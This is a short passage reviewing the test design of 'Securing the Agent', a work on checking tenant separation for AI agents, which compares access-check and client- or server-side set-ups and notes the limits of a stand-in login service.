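*Securing the Agent* has the easiest design to copy for testing separation between client companies. It compares set-ups with and without access checks, and with the agent's steps running on the client side or on the server. It tests with documents, not memories, and uses a simple stand-in for a login service to match each token to a tenant. A firm that copies the design should connect its own login service and backend, because a test with the stand-in cannot detect a backend that sends Omar's ID with Ruth's request.
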